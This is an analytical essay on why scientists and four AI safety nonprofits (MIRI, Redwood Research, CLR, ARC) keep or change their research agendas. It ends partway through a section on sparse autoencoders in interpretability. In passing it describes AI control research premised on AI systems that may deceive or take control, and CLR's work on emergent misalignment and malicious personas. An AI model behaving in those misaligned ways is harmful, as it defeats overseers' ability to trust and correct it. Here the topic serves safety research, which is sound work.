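Models of research communities require assumptions about how much researchers lose by changing subject and how easily newcomers can enter a field. Economists have measured both in other sciences, mostly biomedicine, using the publication and grant records of thousands of people.

Boleslaw Szymanski and colleagues found that few scientists leave their original research focus, according to Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science*. Those who do leave do so gradually and tend to take favorite topics with them. An AI safety researcher who has kept the same subject for ten years is therefore behaving much like other scientists, so the useful question is why scientists in general keep their subjects.

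### What a change of subject costs

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, examined whether researchers' work has less impact when they move away from what they did before. They used more than 25 million papers and more than a million patents. For each paper, they counted how often its references came from each journal, and compared this with the same count for the author's earlier papers. If r is the list of counts for the new paper and q is the list for the earlier ones, then

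size of pivot = 1 − (r · q) ÷ (|r| × |q|)

The result is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the researcher's earlier work, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose a researcher has always cited two journals equally. If half the references in her new paper are to one of them and half are to a journal she has never cited, her pivot is 0.5.

Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the most cited 5 percent in its field and year. About 7.4 percent of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. They found a penalty for larger pivots in nearly every field and in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades.

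Hill and colleagues checked whether the penalty might arise because weaker researchers pivot more often, or because people pivot when their work is already going badly. They compared researchers at different career stages and levels of productivity, with different collaborators and funding, and found the penalty throughout. They also looked at events that researchers hadn't chosen. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who built on it have a reason to move even though they did nothing wrong. These scientists did move further than others, and their work lost impact. The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to a new subject, and the penalty appeared again among those whose earlier work was furthest from it.

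Besides drawing fewer citations, large pivots were less likely to end in a published paper, and patents that involved them had less market value. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the working paper, raised the possibility that the rewards of pivoting come later or that journals' preferences had changed. It also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, and criticized the paper for exploring the benefits of pivoting too little. The last criticism matters for a portfolio, where a less successful paper on a neglected problem can still help the field more.

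Lost expertise can't be the whole explanation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply to a doctoral program outside their previous discipline are at a disadvantage even though they have little expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage, so some of it probably comes from how evaluators see outsiders. But the applicants who switched and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work, so the evaluators' doubts were at least partly justified.

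### How much bad news the penalty can excuse

The pivot penalty supports the specialization explanation's premise that good work depends on accumulated skill, but it also fits the inertia explanation. The penalty is more useful for estimating how poor an agenda's prospects must look before a researcher should leave it.

Suppose a researcher wants to produce hits on important problems, and moving to a new problem would cut her hit rate from 7.4 to 2.2 percent. If only her next paper counts, the new problem would have to be about 3.4 times as important as the old one to justify the move. She could therefore be right to stay even if she learned that another agenda was twice as valuable as her own.

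The penalty matters less over several years, because her later papers on the new problem won't be pivots. Suppose she writes one paper a year for five years and her hit rate recovers completely after the first, which is optimistic. She then loses about 14 percent of her expected hits by moving, and the new problem only has to be about 16 percent more important to make up for the loss. So the penalty is a good reason to finish the current project or wait for clearer evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep an agenda for a decade, unless recovery is very slow.

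In the earlier example of a 20-person field, moving five people from approach B to A after bad news was worthwhile if together they did the work of at least 1.2 experienced researchers. If they lose as much effectiveness as the largest pivots lose in hits, the five do the work of about 1.5. The field still gains from the move, but only by about 0.2 percentage points at first, compared with almost 2 if they had lost no effectiveness. Hit rates are a crude measure of effectiveness, but the result suggests that a field can be slow to reallocate people without losing much in the short run.

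### What it takes to move a scientist

Another way to measure the cost of changing subject is to see how much money scientists require before they do it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Scientists can ask the NIH to fund almost any medical project, but the agency also publishes requests for applications, which set aside money for topics it has chosen. Its staff told Myers that they develop these requests to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Krakovna wanted AI safety grantmakers to do something similar.

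Myers scored how similar each request was to a scientist's earlier publications, then estimated how that similarity and the money offered affected the scientist's chance of applying. Bigger grants attract more competitors, which deters some scientists and can make them look less interested in money than they are. Myers therefore estimated how many rivals each scientist would expect and included that number in the model.

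Money mattered, but similarity mattered much more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, so a 10 percent increase in expected funding changes the similarity of a scientist's work by only about 1 percent.

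The NIH would have to offer a scientist about four times as much money to get them to change subject by one standard deviation. In an early abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the figure was an extra $1 million a year. The change itself is small. In one of Myers's examples, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. It would take the fourfold increase to get that scientist to choose a more typical next project, such as a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, over a very similar one, such as a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys.

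Myers's estimate combines all the reasons scientists keep their subject. Some are material, such as laboratory equipment that often costs more than $100,000 an item. Others include habits of thought, personal preferences and social influences. We therefore can't use the estimate to distinguish deliberate specialization from inertia.

The outcomes after scientists moved are more informative. Targeted grants led to at least as many publications as ordinary ones, and the winners tended to keep their new direction. If scientists had mainly been protecting skills they couldn't replace, we might expect targeted grants to lead to fewer publications. However, Myers suggests that more productive scientists pursued these grants, which could hide a loss in output from switching. The results therefore slightly favor inertia over deliberate specialization, but not conclusively.

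High switching costs may even be good for a field. Myers's slides describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists divide their time between a technology that is profitable now and one that may become profitable later. Someone who improves the second technology may be overtaken by others before she earns anything from it, so scientists give it less time than would be best for society. If some scientists can't easily leave the neglected technology, more work gets done on it. Myers would like to see research on how close actual switching costs are to the best level for society.

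### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents eventually die, not because anyone persuades them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea on ordinary biomedical research. They note that earlier studies had found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas, but they thought leading scientists might have more influence over ordinary research, where no discovery is so convincing that everyone has to accept it.

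The study covered 12,935 elite life scientists, of whom 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61. A scientist may move to another university or retire because the field is declining, but a death, especially a sudden one, usually has nothing to do with the state of the field. Each death therefore works as a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing much as an experimenter would.

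Azoulay and colleagues used an algorithm that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 small subfields in which the scientists had worked. One of the subfields of Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, contained papers similar to an article on yeast that his laboratory had published in *Science*. The researchers compared these subfields with 31,142 others, built in the same way around papers by elite scientists who were still alive. The control papers had appeared in the same journals and years and had similar numbers of authors and citations.

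| Papers by other scientists in the subfield | Change after the death, relative to controls |
|---|---|
| All papers | Up 5.2%, but possibly by chance |
| Papers by the dead scientist's collaborators | Down 20.7% |
| Papers by everyone else | Up 8.6% |
| Papers by everyone else that rank in the top 1% for citations | Up about 38% |
| Papers by everyone else in the bottom quarter for citations | Little change |

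The new papers mostly came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the dead scientist's rivals within it. These outsiders worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer ideas and literature from elsewhere. They didn't generally overturn what researchers in the field believed.

It seems more likely that outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to compete with a famous scientist than because the stars had blocked them. The increase was about 13 percent when the star had been above the median for citations and 4 percent when the star had been below it. Akerlof and Michaillat's model, in which biased senior scientists keep rivals from being promoted, might suggest blocking, but only three of the 452 stars had served on NIH funding panels in the five years before their deaths, and only three had been journal editors.

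Surviving collaborators may have kept outsiders away too. When a more highly cited star died, outsiders' output rose by about 14 percent if few or none of the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, and didn't rise if more did. Outsiders also seemed to enter less readily when a subfield's researchers mostly worked with one another or relied on a narrow set of ideas. These comparisons are only correlations, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

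### Did the leaders hold their fields in place?

The surge of highly cited papers suggests that the leaders' presence had kept useful ideas out. Growth was also greatest in subfields where the leader's work had been losing momentum, where we would expect persistence to do the most harm. This is evidence for field-level inertia.

But this can happen without anyone in these fields being stubborn. In Kitcher's model, researchers avoid an approach if they expect little credit for joining it, and a field with a dominant leader offers newcomers little credit. Outsiders might sensibly work elsewhere until the leader dies and then move in. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers didn't publish more in total, so at least some of their new papers replaced papers they would have written in other fields. The new papers were well cited, but nobody knows how valuable the papers they replaced would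 have been.

The study also doesn't show whether the leaders would have changed their minds in response to evidence. A leader could revise their views constantly and still deter outsiders by being famous. Similarly, if new approaches to an AI safety organization's subject flourished after its founder left, that would suggest that the founder had discouraged other approaches, but not that the founder had ignored evidence against the organization's own.

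### Which findings carry over to AI safety

AI safety differs from biomedicine in ways that affect how well these results apply to it. It is a young field, many of its organizations are small, and the systems it studies change within months. The studies also follow individuals and subfields, while the dispute here is about organizations.

Some version of the pivot penalty probably applies. Someone who moves from interpretability to writing policy has a lot to learn, and the evidence on doctoral applicants suggests that evaluators will doubt her before she has produced anything. But for most moves the penalty is probably smaller than the drop from 7.4 to 2.2, because a young field has less established knowledge to catch up on and the experts who stay also have to keep learning. If Apollo is right that tests of current models can't show what later ones will do, some of its expertise will lose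 value with each new generation of models. General skills, such as designing careful experiments, are useful on many agendas.

The pandemic is a better comparison for AI safety than ordinary biomedicine is, because its research subject also changed quickly and nobody had years of experience with it. Researchers whose earlier work was further from the pandemic still did worse, so a fast-moving subject doesn't remove the penalty for changing subject. It does make keeping the same subject riskier, because the most important problem may be a new one.

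Myers's fourfold price is much less likely to apply to AI safety. Researchers there don't need a new laboratory to change agenda, and they can often use the same computers and models. NIH applicants could also ignore a request for applications and seek money for something else, whereas a small nonprofit that depends on one or two funders may have no such alternative and may change direction for a modest grant. A funder can therefore probably fill a research gap for less money than the NIH can. Personal preferences could raise the price, because some people join a safety organization because they believe in its particular threat model. But an organization's decision to change agenda at its main funder's request shows little about how it responds to evidence.

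Scientists who won targeted grants kept their new direction, which may matter more for AI safety than the price of the switch. If AI safety organizations do the same, a two-year grant could determine what an organization works on for much longer, even after the funder's reason for choosing that work no longer applies.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. They expect fields where people work alone or in very small groups to change more easily, and fields that depend on expensive equipment to favor insiders. AI safety partly resembles both kinds of field. Anyone can start writing about threat models, but work on the most capable systems may require access that only AI companies can give. Azoulay and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply to industrial research, where the market influences which problems people work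 on.

The finding that famous people discourage newcomers plausibly applies to AI safety, where a few founders are closely identified with particular agendas. The finding that close networks keep outsiders away plausibly applies too, because safety organizations are closely connected. However, founders who leave an organization usually keep working and may compete with it, so a departure won't open up a subject as a death does. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping can be useful when a field is new, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's work. An established agenda that discourages alternatives may therefore do less harm in AI safety than in an older field, at least for a while.

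The speed of renewal is the finding that applies least well to AI safety. It took about five years for outsiders' extra papers to make up for the papers that collaborators stopped writing. Biomedicine can wait that long, but several generations of AI systems appear in five years. If AI safety can adopt new ideas only after its leaders leave, those ideas may come too late to be useful.

An organization can also hire people who already know the new subject, which an individual can't do. Redwood Research, a small safety nonprofit, has changed its main line of work more than once, so pivoting is evidently feasible for at least some organizations. Hiring avoids much of the penalty that individuals face when they change subject, but it requires money and leaders willing to recruit people who disagree with the old agenda. If an organization has both and still keeps an agenda that has clearly failed,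 the difficulty of retraining its staff is a weak justification.

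## How four organizations changed or kept their agendas

Changing agendas may be harder for an organization than studies of individual scientists suggest. A scientist who changes subject risks losing citations, but an organization also has to find work for its staff and persuade donors to pay for something different. Four AI safety nonprofits have written enough about themselves to show what they did: MIRI, Redwood Research, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Alignment Research Center. Three have changed their agendas, and the fourth has kept to one line of theory for years. Their basic accounts of how AI could lead to disaster have changed much less, apart from a reversal in MIRI's earliest days.

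### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The plan assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral, according to MIRI's (2024) history of its own strategy. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make such an AI safe, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. This is the only clear reversal of a threat model in the four histories, and it happened when MIRI was about three years old and had little to lose.

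MIRI's later changes were mostly to its agenda. From about 2006 to 2012 it worked mainly on building communities of people interested in existential risk and in better reasoning. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, theoretical work on basic questions such as how a system can reason about a larger world that contains it. In 2016 it added a second agenda closer to machine learning. Its leaders described this as the natural result of hiring researchers with their own views, not as a shift in strategy, so it is a case of turnover. MIRI cut back the second agenda in 2017 because, according to its review of that year, the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research (MIRI, 2018).

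MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) also reported that senior staff now thought human-level AI would probably arrive sooner than they had expected, partly because AI research was attracting more excitement and money. That year MIRI began a new program that relied more on engineering. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described its aims in *2018 update* (2018), though MIRI kept the technical details private. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. Soares thought that systems trained this way would be too opaque to align. He presented the program as a set of new approaches to the problem MIRI already worked on, and wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

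In December 2019 MIRI still saw steady progress on the project but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the theory was flawed, the problem was too hard or MIRI had done the work badly. MIRI stopped partly because he thought powerful AI might arrive before such a slow program could finish. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments.

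The admission is good evidence that MIRI responds to bad news about its own research, because this program had been its largest for several years. It would be stronger evidence if MIRI had named a milestone beforehand, but in 2018 Soares had stated only an expectation, without saying what result would show he was wrong. He had also warned that the evidence of progress would be mostly abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. MIRI was also financially secure enough to be frank. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from others during 2020, and it postponed its usual winter fundraiser until its plans were clearer.

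Even after the bad news, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and expected their next work to look unlike the popular research directions. This could be stubbornness, but a funder would want the same behavior from a group whose job is to explore unusual assumptions.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, while supporting its older research on a smaller scale and writing up its views. In 2023 it made policy and communications its priority, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI said that alignment research had gone too slowly, both at MIRI and elsewhere. It also said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made it more plausible that developers could build a catastrophic AI with few or no new algorithmic ideas, and that the public and policymakers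 had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it had predicted. MIRI still thought the new plan was very unlikely to succeed, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to. One of its researchers published a dissent alongside the announcement.

MIRI took longer to carry out the change than to decide on it. Its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024), described 2024 as a year of hiring and training staff for the new teams, so the new organization was mostly in place about four years after the admission of failure. According to MIRI (2025), by December 2025 it had about seven people working on communications and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement. It did only a small amount of in-house alignment research after its agent foundations team left. Soares and Yudkowsky had published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2026 MIRI started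 a channel for AI news and analysis and published policy memos.

### What MIRI did not change

Shah divides threat models into a development model and a risk model. MIRI has revised its development model at least twice, in 2017 and 2023, both times toward powerful AI arriving sooner or more easily, but its risk model has hardly changed. In 2018 Soares feared that training would produce systems whose internal aims differ from the ones their developers wanted, much as evolution selected people for having children but produced people who use birth control. The 2025 book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die.

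This isn't obviously inertia, because the failure MIRI admitted in 2020 gave it no reason to revise its risk model. Failing to find a safer alternative to ordinary training is no reason to think ordinary training is safe. Other evidence, such as the behavior of language models, could bear on the risk model, but people dispute whether that behavior refuted MIRI's expectations.

However, MIRI's new agenda may make its threat model harder to revise. In 2015, it could have decided that the danger was smaller than it had thought and still done useful mathematics, but now its main product is a warning about that danger. One commenter on the 2024 announcement worried that if alignment research seemed to make progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that it could never switch to another message about AI risk.

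Another commenter was sorry to see MIRI put less weight on research. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same background assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. This is close to Krakovna's argument for diversity, and it suggests that a pivot can leave a gap in the portfolio even if it is a sensible response to evidence. But MIRI could argue that its new work also fills a gap and suits its experience, which is a specialist's reason for choosing an agenda. In 2024 it told potential donors that few scientists were explaining the danger candidly to policymakers and the public, and that it had experience in spreading such ideas.

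Hannan and colleagues would expect a change this deep to drain an organization's resources, and MIRI did shrink for a while, with annual spending falling from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. It relied largely on donations from 2020 and 2021 and did not know whether the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund communications. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. New donors outnumbered returning ones 195 to 155, but the returning donors gave 62 percent of the money from individuals. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

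Moskovitz is also the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, so MIRI's largest backer in 2026 was already paying for much of its work in 2020, when that work was completely different. At least in this case, fear of losing the main donor would have been a poor reason to keep a failing agenda. But MIRI couldn't have known that in 2020, and an organization without several years of savings might have closed before finding out.

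### Redwood Research

Redwood changed faster. It began research in mid-2021 with six or seven staff and a single project on adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and then use those failures to improve it. Redwood wanted a filter so reliable that a story-writing model would never describe anyone getting injured. The filter fell well short, and in 2022 staff still found failures just by sampling the model's output at random.

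In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025, Redwood's leaders, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, say they decided in late 2021 that the adversarial training project had gone well, a conclusion Shlegeris now thinks was premature. They kept some people on it and moved others to interpretability, which became the organization's main focus for about a year. Redwood's researchers developed a way to score how well an explanation of a network's behavior matches what the network does. When they applied it to explanations that people had already proposed, the scores were unimpressive. In December 2022, during a week's break in a training program he was running, Shlegeris asked himself whether the work deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and became much more pessimistic about it.

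Redwood tried several smaller projects in the first half of 2023. Then Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, suggested spending the last 20 minutes of a meeting discussing what they would do if they had to align AI systems right away. Greenblatt ended up working on the question for months. He and Shlegeris noticed that most of the promising measures worked by limiting what the AI could do or catching it when it misbehaved, so they didn't depend on the AI being trustworthy. Redwood called this approach AI control and made it its new agenda. It completed the first paper in about four months, with two or three people working on it at a time.

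Redwood replaced its main line of work twice in about two and a half years, but its central concern was still that AI systems might take control from people. Unlike the earlier projects, control research is based on the assumption that developers may fail to make their systems trustworthy and would then need some protection.

Many of Redwood's staff didn't stay through the change in agenda. Redwood had about 20 people in mid-2022, counting interns, but only four full-time staff when it wrote the control paper. Later it was down to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, and by 2025 it had grown back to 12. Some people left because they preferred interpretability, and Shlegeris wanted some of them to go. Turnover therefore accounted for much of the change in agenda, but the leaders had changed their minds first. Akerlof and Michaillat's model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that senior scientists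 never change their minds.

### The dispute over Redwood's pivots

In March 2023, before Redwood had settled on control, anonymous critics published a long assessment of it. They wrote that at least two of its pivots had been unnecessarily disruptive and that several people had lost their jobs in each. They blamed this partly on a lack of senior machine learning researchers, who might have tested the ideas before Redwood hired people to work on them. They found the failure of adversarial training unsurprising, because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing at similar problems. They also questioned why Redwood had brought in 30 to 50 junior people for an interpretability program when it didn't plan to continue that agenda for more than another six months. Yet they praised its willingness to pivot, saying they had seen many other organizations, especially academic labs, become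 stuck on a single poor agenda.

Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, agreed that growing too quickly had been its most important mistake and said that two people at Open Philanthropy had warned him about it more than once. But he rejected the suggestion that Redwood hadn't understood the field. It had reviewed the earlier research and talked to experts before starting.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised the project, defended the choice of problem. He argued that any ambitious project that fails can look obviously doomed afterwards, and that much of the point of research is to show that an unlikely idea works. He thought Redwood had gone wrong in the execution. In one later phase, it took several months to give up on an approach it could have judged in one or two, partly because it didn't know the literature well enough.

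The critics thought the pivots had done too much damage, while Steinhardt thought at least one should have come sooner. Both can be right, because four people who drop an idea after two months lose very little, while a team of fifteen that drops it after a year loses a lot, and some of them lose their jobs. Shlegeris later drew a similar lesson, that an organization should work out what it wants to do before it hires many people. The critique therefore gives little support to the view that Redwood should have kept either agenda, and more to the idea that organizations create their own inertia by hiring early.

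Of the changes in these histories, Redwood's decision to end its adversarial training project comes closest to a fair test of responsiveness, because the project was at first all of Redwood's research and it missed a clear target. The likelihood ratio should still be lower than the 5 in the invented example. Redwood was about a year old and had little reputation tied to the method, and a young organization might drop a failed project whether or not it would later become inert.

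After the control paper, Redwood's leaders seriously considered closing the organization. They thought AI companies would have to carry out the ideas, so they planned to publicize the paper, dissolve Redwood and take jobs at those companies. They told staff who asked that jobs at Redwood weren't secure, and they were reluctant to hire. Leaders who cared mainly about keeping their organization alive would be unlikely to make such a plan. However, they dropped it, and Greenblatt said only that a number of different factors were involved. Perhaps they found good reasons to think outsiders could do the work better, or perhaps closing was just harder than carrying on.

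### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works on s-risks, meaning outcomes in which advanced AI causes suffering on an enormous scale. During 2025 it narrowed its research to two main subjects but continued to focus on s-risks.

CLR's experimental researchers now study how language models acquire undesirable personas. They helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave maliciously in unrelated situations. Its conceptual researchers work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how two parties bargain that leave each at least as well off as under the original approach, however the bargaining turns out. For example, two AI systems might agree to settle a dispute by simulating a war instead of fighting one. CLR hopes to persuade AI companies to make such agreements more likely.

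CLR explains the change by saying that malicious personas would be an especially worrying form of misalignment for anyone concerned with extreme suffering. It was also encouraged that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had followed up on the research. It doesn't attribute the change to any failed project. Turnover probably mattered too. The executive director stepped down in January 2025, one of the two people who replaced him left in August, and someone else now leads the experimental work. A year is only a rough figure for how long the change took, because CLR describes the result as a clarification of its focus and some of the conceptual work built on earlier internal research.

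AI companies' attention to personas provides a small test of the specialization explanation, which predicts that CLR would move on to something more neglected. Instead, CLR plans to expand its research on personas in 2026 and to collaborate more with the rest of the field, which looks more like Akerlof and Michaillat's model. But CLR also has unpublished research on what kinds of training might make an AI spiteful, which is closer to its mission than the general study of personas. If CLR concentrates on spite and leaves the broader subject to the companies, that would fit the specialization explanation.

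### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the clearest case of persistence. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, founded it in 2021. Its first major report was about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice gives up on in Wentworth's story. ARC kept working on it, and from 2022 its theorists looked for a mathematical way to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, using arguments that could fall short of proof and that people might not be able to read.

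ARC wrote that it sought such explanations because they could solve several problems at once. With an explanation of a model's normal behavior, developers could notice when it gave an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason. They could also estimate the chance of a catastrophic action too rare to appear in testing. ARC's progress reports have mostly dealt with smaller intermediate problems, such as estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. When ARC developed a quite different line of work, testing models for dangerous abilities, the team doing it became a separate organization, METR, and the theorists continued their existing research.

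David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in a 2025 critique of the agenda that serious obstacles remained both in finding the explanations and in using them to detect anomalies or estimate rare risks. His critique deserves some weight because he had worked on these problems at ARC. But people who leave a research program are likely to be more pessimistic about it than those who stay, so one former member's opinion isn't enough to judge how promising it is.

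Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that in Redwood's early days, they thought ARC might make enough theoretical progress within a couple of months to point to a good solution to the whole alignment problem. That didn't happen, but this was Redwood's hope, so it doesn't show that ARC missed a milestone of its own.

Under Kitcher's model, a small group should spend years on a theoretical long shot, provided that few others are working on it, but an inert group would do the same. ARC's agenda aims at a complete solution, so it produces few intermediate results that could show it to be wrong, and a theorist who meets an obstacle can always hope to find a way around it. ARC's persistence is therefore about as likely under deliberate specialization as under inertia, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The obstacles that Matolcsi listed are more useful than the number of years, because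 they are specific problems for ARC to answer.

### Comparing the four

| Organization | What changed | What stayed | Evidence behind the change | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 program | Main research agenda | Risk model and low opinion of other approaches | Slow progress and loss of hope among its leaders | About three years to abandon |
| MIRI, policy and communications | Agenda, methods and much of the staff | Risk model | Slow alignment research, stronger language models, public interest | Over two years to choose, then more than a year to build teams |
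| Redwood | Agenda twice, and most of the staff | Concern about AI takeover | A missed target, then poor scores for explanations | About a year for each abandoned agenda |
| CLR | Focus of the agenda, and its leaders | Concern about extreme suffering | Relevance to its mission and interest from others | About a year |
| ARC | Subproblems and applications | Threat model and central theoretical aim | None that led it to abandon the agenda | No change of agenda since 2022 |

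The organizations changed their threat models less than their agendas, as we should expect even from responsive ones. One reason is that most of the bad news in these histories was about whether a method worked, and very little was about whether AI is dangerous.

How long each of the four organizations keeps its agenda depends mostly on how quickly its subject provides feedback. An organization with fast feedback will change its agenda more often than an equally open-minded one with slow feedback. Redwood ran experiments that could fail within months. MIRI had to judge how much clearer its leaders' thinking had become, and ARC is looking for a theory that it may find all at once or never.

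These organizations seldom cite what the rest of the field is doing as a reason for changing agendas, although the specialization explanation depends on such reasons. MIRI did so when it noted how few scientists were speaking to policymakers. Redwood's leaders now reason similarly when they look for fairly easy work that might not get done otherwise. But Redwood took up interpretability shortly after Anthropic had shared its unpublished results, partly because the direction seemed promising and partly because Shlegeris thought it suited his talents. When the organizations gave up an agenda, it was usually because the work was going badly, not because another group was covering it. This suggests more strongly that they respond to evidence than that they coordinate.

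The four cases are also not independent of one another. Shlegeris worked on MIRI's 2017 program before helping to start Redwood. Christiano proposed one of Redwood's original projects and sat on its board while running ARC. MIRI helped set up an office space for Redwood and other groups. If these people are all unusually willing to admit mistakes, or unusually attached to one picture of the danger, they may have learned it from one another. Shlegeris's move also shows how a field can adapt before an organization does, since he had already left MIRI's failing program for a new organization with a different agenda.

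### Why self-written histories flatter their authors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the organizations themselves, usually from their leaders and often from documents meant to raise money or attract staff. CLR described its new focus in a request for $400,000. Soares's 2018 account of the new research was partly meant to recruit software engineers. Authors in this position have reason to present changes as thoughtful responses to evidence and to leave out luck, quarrels and money.

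MIRI's accounts of its own history have changed with their purpose. In 2018, Soares emphasized continuity, saying that the new research was closely connected with agent foundations, which remained a major focus. By 2024, when MIRI was explaining another change of strategy, it treated 2017 to 2020 as a distinct phase and its history as a series of revisions. A year later, MIRI told donors on its fundraising page that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. But according to the 2024 account, MIRI began by trying to speed AI up and then spent about six years mainly building communities. The 2024 account also leaves out that MIRI's leaders expected for years that MIRI, or a group very like it, would build the decisive AI itself.

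Memory is another source of error, since Redwood's leaders were describing events from two to four years earlier. Shlegeris wished he had better records of what they had imagined at each point. People who lost their jobs in the pivots might well describe them differently. Documents from the time aren't necessarily more reliable. Redwood's first announcement of its adversarial training results made the project sound more successful than it was, and Redwood published a correction after readers complained. Shlegeris recalls feeling pressure to project strength because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff.

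An organization that admits its last agenda failed looks honest and responsive, which makes its current agenda more credible. The mistakes that Redwood's leaders regret are mostly about execution, such as growing too fast or running projects for too long. MIRI admits to one serious error in its threat model, but it corrected that error more than 20 years ago, and the correction has motivated all its work since. None of the four organizations has published a history that concludes its present fears are exaggerated. That may be because the fears are justified, but an organization that no longer had them would also be less likely to survive to write such a history.

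The sample leaves out organizations that closed, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. Suppose 40 organizations learn that their agendas are failing, and half of them change course. If 30 percent of those that change later close, compared with 60 percent of those that don't, 14 that changed and 8 that didn't will remain. Changers will then make up 64 percent of the survivors, though they were only 50 percent of the original group. If changing is the riskier choice, as Hannan and Freeman believed, and the closure rates are reversed, changers will make up only 36 percent of the survivors. Nobody has counted closures in AI safety in a way that would show which case is closer to the truth.

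Redwood was nearly one of the missing cases. If Shlegeris and Greenblatt had dissolved it after the control paper, they would have taken jobs at AI companies, and there would probably be no four-hour account of why Redwood changed its agenda.

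## Different responses to the same disappointing results in interpretability

MIRI, Redwood, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Alignment Research Center are hard to compare because each was responding to different evidence. If one organization drops its agenda and another doesn't, the second may have had better results. A matched comparison of teams that saw much the same evidence reduces this problem. If those teams responded differently, the reason is probably something other than the evidence, such as their skills, their earlier beliefs or how much they had already invested.

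Research on the inner workings of neural networks nearly provides such a comparison. In 2025, several groups found that one of the field's main tools performed worse than much simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its agenda that year. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and the startup Goodfire kept trying to fully understand networks, though Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's.

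### Reverse-engineering and sparse autoencoders

A neural network's behavior results from millions or billions of numbers set during training, rather than from rules someone wrote by hand. Reverse-engineering a network means working out from those numbers the steps it takes to produce an answer, much as a programmer might reconstruct how a program works from its machine code. The ambitious version of this research aims for near-complete understanding, which might let developers check directly whether a model is deceiving them.

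A network processing text produces a list of numbers, called an activation, at each point. Networks seem to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, by spreading each concept over many numbers and using each number for many concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes activations harder to read than if each number stood for one concept. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the long-term hopes of Anthropic's team and treated superposition as the problem to solve first.

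A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo superposition. It converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then uses the latents to build a copy of x. Training looks for the version that minimizes

(difference between x and its copy)² + λ × (number of latents that are not zero)

The first term rewards accurate copies, the second rewards using few latents at a time, and λ sets the balance between them. DeepMind trained some autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, of which only a small fraction are active at any point in a text. Researchers hoped each latent would stand for one concept a person could recognize.

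### The results that disappointed Google DeepMind

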